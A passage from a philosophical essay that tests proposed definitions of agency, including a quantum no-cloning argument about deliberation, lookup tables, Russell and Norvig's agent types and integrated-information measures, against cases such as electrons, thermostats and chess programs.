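Suppose the agent wants to put a qubit in state 0, and can either leave it alone or flip it. It tries each action on a separate qubit and then acts on a third. If only one trial produces a 0, the agent should repeat that trial's action on the third qubit. This works perfectly when the qubits all start in state 0 or all start in state 1. When they start in a combination of the two, the linearity of quantum mechanics forces the agent to do a combination of both actions.

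Take a qubit that has a 75% chance of giving 0. The best action is to leave it alone, which succeeds 75% of the time. The circuit that Adlam and colleagues describe has a weight of 9/16 on leaving it alone, 1/16 on flipping it, and 6/16 on a tie, in which it does a mixture that succeeds half the time. Its overall chance of success is

(9/16)(3/4) + (1/16)(1/4) + (6/16)(1/2) = 0.625.

The agent would have done better not to deliberate at all.

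However, this circuit tries each action only once. If it instead tried each action on 25 qubits and then performed the one that produced more 0s, leaving the qubit alone would produce more 0s in all but about one in 8,000 runs. A quantum operation can count the results and act on the total without any measurement. The choice will never be perfect, and two nearly equal actions would need many more trials to tell apart. But Adlam and colleagues say that an agent need only choose reliably, not succeed every time. They could reply that a large collection of results starts to behave classically. Even so, their proof rules out a perfect choice more clearly than a reliable one.

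### Does this exclude the electron?

The no-cloning theorem applies to systems of any size, so even a quantum computer with a million qubits can't copy unknown states. But a single qubit can store a copy if we know in advance that the original is in one of two fully distinguishable states, such as 0 and 1. Laux and Cavalcanti's reflex agent copies states this way.

Adlam and colleagues use the same point to explain how people can be agents in a quantum world. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which keeps them in states with fairly definite positions. Information about such states is easy to copy.

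So if an electron's surroundings offer it only "up" and "down", the requirement to compare actions prevents it from being an agent, but the theorem doesn't. To compare two actions, a system has to keep their results separate while it chooses, and a spin with two distinguishable states can't hold both. The electron's position has many more possible values, but the electron doesn't use them to try out actions. This is a principled reason to exclude the electron, but it has little to do with quantum mechanics, and it also excludes the thermostat and probably the bacterium.

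The quantum case does sharpen the distinction between responding and deliberating. A purely quantum system can respond exactly, because turning an input into an action by a single calculation doesn't require copies of the input. Deliberating requires copies because it runs several calculations on the same input. Adlam and colleagues accept that in classical systems, where copying is easy, the difference is a matter of degree.

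### Lookup tables

An agent that looks up the best action in a table doesn't need to compare anything, but Adlam and colleagues argue that this is feasible only in simple environments. If a situation has 20 relevant features with 10 possible values each, the table needs 10²⁰ entries. If a situation or goal isn't in the table, the agent can only guess from similar entries. Adlam and colleagues conclude that anything that reliably chooses well in a complex environment must represent how each action would turn out. They cite the theorem of Richens and colleagues in support, though that theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model it contains.

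Their conclusion is too strong if the agent's goals are fixed. In the walking example, let p be the chance of rain, and suppose taking the bus is worth 0 and walking is worth 5 − 10p. The bus is then better whenever rain is more than 50% likely. Someone could follow this rule perfectly without representing that rain makes people wet.

The model becomes useful when something changes. Suppose you buy a raincoat, so that rain lowers the value of walking by 2 instead of 10. Walking is now worth at least 3 whatever the weather. If you can predict the consequences of walking, you can see this at once, but if you follow the old rule, you will still take the bus.

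Many chess programs compare moves for most of the game, but look up the best move in a table when only a few pieces are left. If agency requires comparing actions, such a program stops being an agent just as its play becomes perfect. This result is less strange if, like Barandiaran and colleagues, we say that a system is an agent for a particular interaction and not in everything it does.

### The cost of expected utility

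Adlam and colleagues describe an agent as having "values or desires" and assigning probabilities to outcomes. This is close to Davidson's account of action in terms of beliefs and desires, so the definition as it stands fails the independence test. They could remove most of the mental vocabulary. In their qubit circuits, the agent is certain what each action would do, and utility is just closeness to a target state, though someone still has to choose that target.

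Adlam and colleagues don't claim to have found the weakest kind of agency. They refer to a classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in which a thermostat is a simple reflex agent and a robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been is a model-based reflex agent. A robot taxi may be a goal-based agent, which looks for a route that reaches the destination in time, or a utility-based agent, which looks for the best combination of time, cost and comfort. Adlam and colleagues are interested in utility-based agents because they want to explain human deliberation. The vacuum cleaner already satisfies Barzegar and colleagues' definition, since it builds a model and uses it.

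Requiring agents to choose the best action also excludes anyone who settles for one that is good enough. Briegel and Müller think it is implausible that people generally rank their options and pick the best. Their own model instead just becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned rewards.

A weaker definition could keep the comparison and drop the third condition. The system would have to produce a separate internal result for each of at least two actions, and its behavior would have to depend on those results. This definition would still exclude the river bed and include the chess computer while it is comparing moves.

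This version also helps explain how a model can be wrong. When the system performs one of the actions, we can check the internal result for that action against what happens. We would still need a way to decide which internal result corresponds to which outcome. But the same correspondence would have to work for many actions and situations, so an observer would have much less freedom to choose it than we had when we attributed beliefs about Mars to the thermostat.

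### Integration

Kagan and colleagues classify a system by the most complex processing it contains. A doorstop with an adaptive memristor glued to it is therefore in Class III, although the memristor has no effect on the door. We might try to exclude such cases by requiring a system's parts to work as a whole.

Barzegar and colleagues take an integration condition from Larissa Albantakis, Giulio Tononi and colleagues. It requires every group of parts in an agent to constrain the others and be constrained by them, beyond any influence from outside. The system is then irreducible, meaning that we can't fully describe what it does by describing its parts separately.

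Integrated information theory provides a measure of this. The basic idea is to divide a system in two where the division makes the least difference, and calculate how much less information its present state then gives about its past and future. Suppose two switches copy each other's position at every step. Their present positions determine both of their next positions, which is 2 bits of information. We divide the pair by replacing the signals between them with random ones. Their present positions then give no information about the next ones, so the pair is integrated. If each switch instead keeps its own position, the present positions still give 2 bits about the next ones, but dividing the pair loses none of that information, so the pair is not integrated.

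The full measure, Φ, combines the results for many groups of parts. Under the theory, a system's boundary lies around the group with the highest Φ, so an observer doesn't have to choose the boundary. If the doorstop and the glued memristor don't affect each other, the pair has a Φ of zero.

Integrated information theory is also a theory of consciousness. It derives the form of Φ from assumptions about conscious experience and treats Φ as a measure of how conscious a system is. If the theory is right, any agent that meets the condition is at least slightly conscious, which is why Barzegar and colleagues class Tononi's account as strong.

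We can calculate Φ without accepting any of this. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia do so in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* for a model with three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects both the environment and the sensor. They varied how strongly the motor affected the sensor. When the effect was strong, the sensor and motor together had a higher Φ than the whole system, but they barely responded to the environment. When it was weak, all three units formed the most integrated whole, so no separate agent stood out. At intermediate strengths, the boundary of the most integrated group moved back and forth.

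Aguilera and colleagues suggest that this movement is a sign of agency, because it resembles an agent opening and closing its contact with the world. If ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of the whole system, their measure is

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|,

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. If ΔΦ alternates equally between 0.2 and −0.2, A is 0.2. If it is always 0.2, A is zero. The measure doesn't mention consciousness. But without the theory of consciousness, we need another reason to prefer this formula for Φ to other measures of how closely parts are connected.

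Integration also gives mixed results for the test cases. An electron far from any field fails, because its spin and motion barely affect each other. A whole river bed probably has little integration, because we could divide it across the middle and lose only the contacts along the dividing line. But a small cluster of interlocking grains might be more integrated, and we wouldn't ordinarily call it an agent. A thermostat, its heater and the room affect one another in a loop, so the most integrated system may include the room.

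The integration condition can exclude even systems that compare actions. Suppose a circuit passes information in one direction only, from a sensor to a prediction for each of two actions, and then to a choice between them. The later parts never constrain the earlier ones, so the circuit isn't integrated in the required sense.

We can also exclude the doorstop and memristor more simply, without calculating Φ, by requiring that the process that supposedly makes something an agent affects what that thing does. The memristor fails this test because it doesn't affect the door. Similarly, if one computer predicts the results of two chess moves and another, unconnected computer picks one of the moves at random, the pair doesn't choose by comparing moves.
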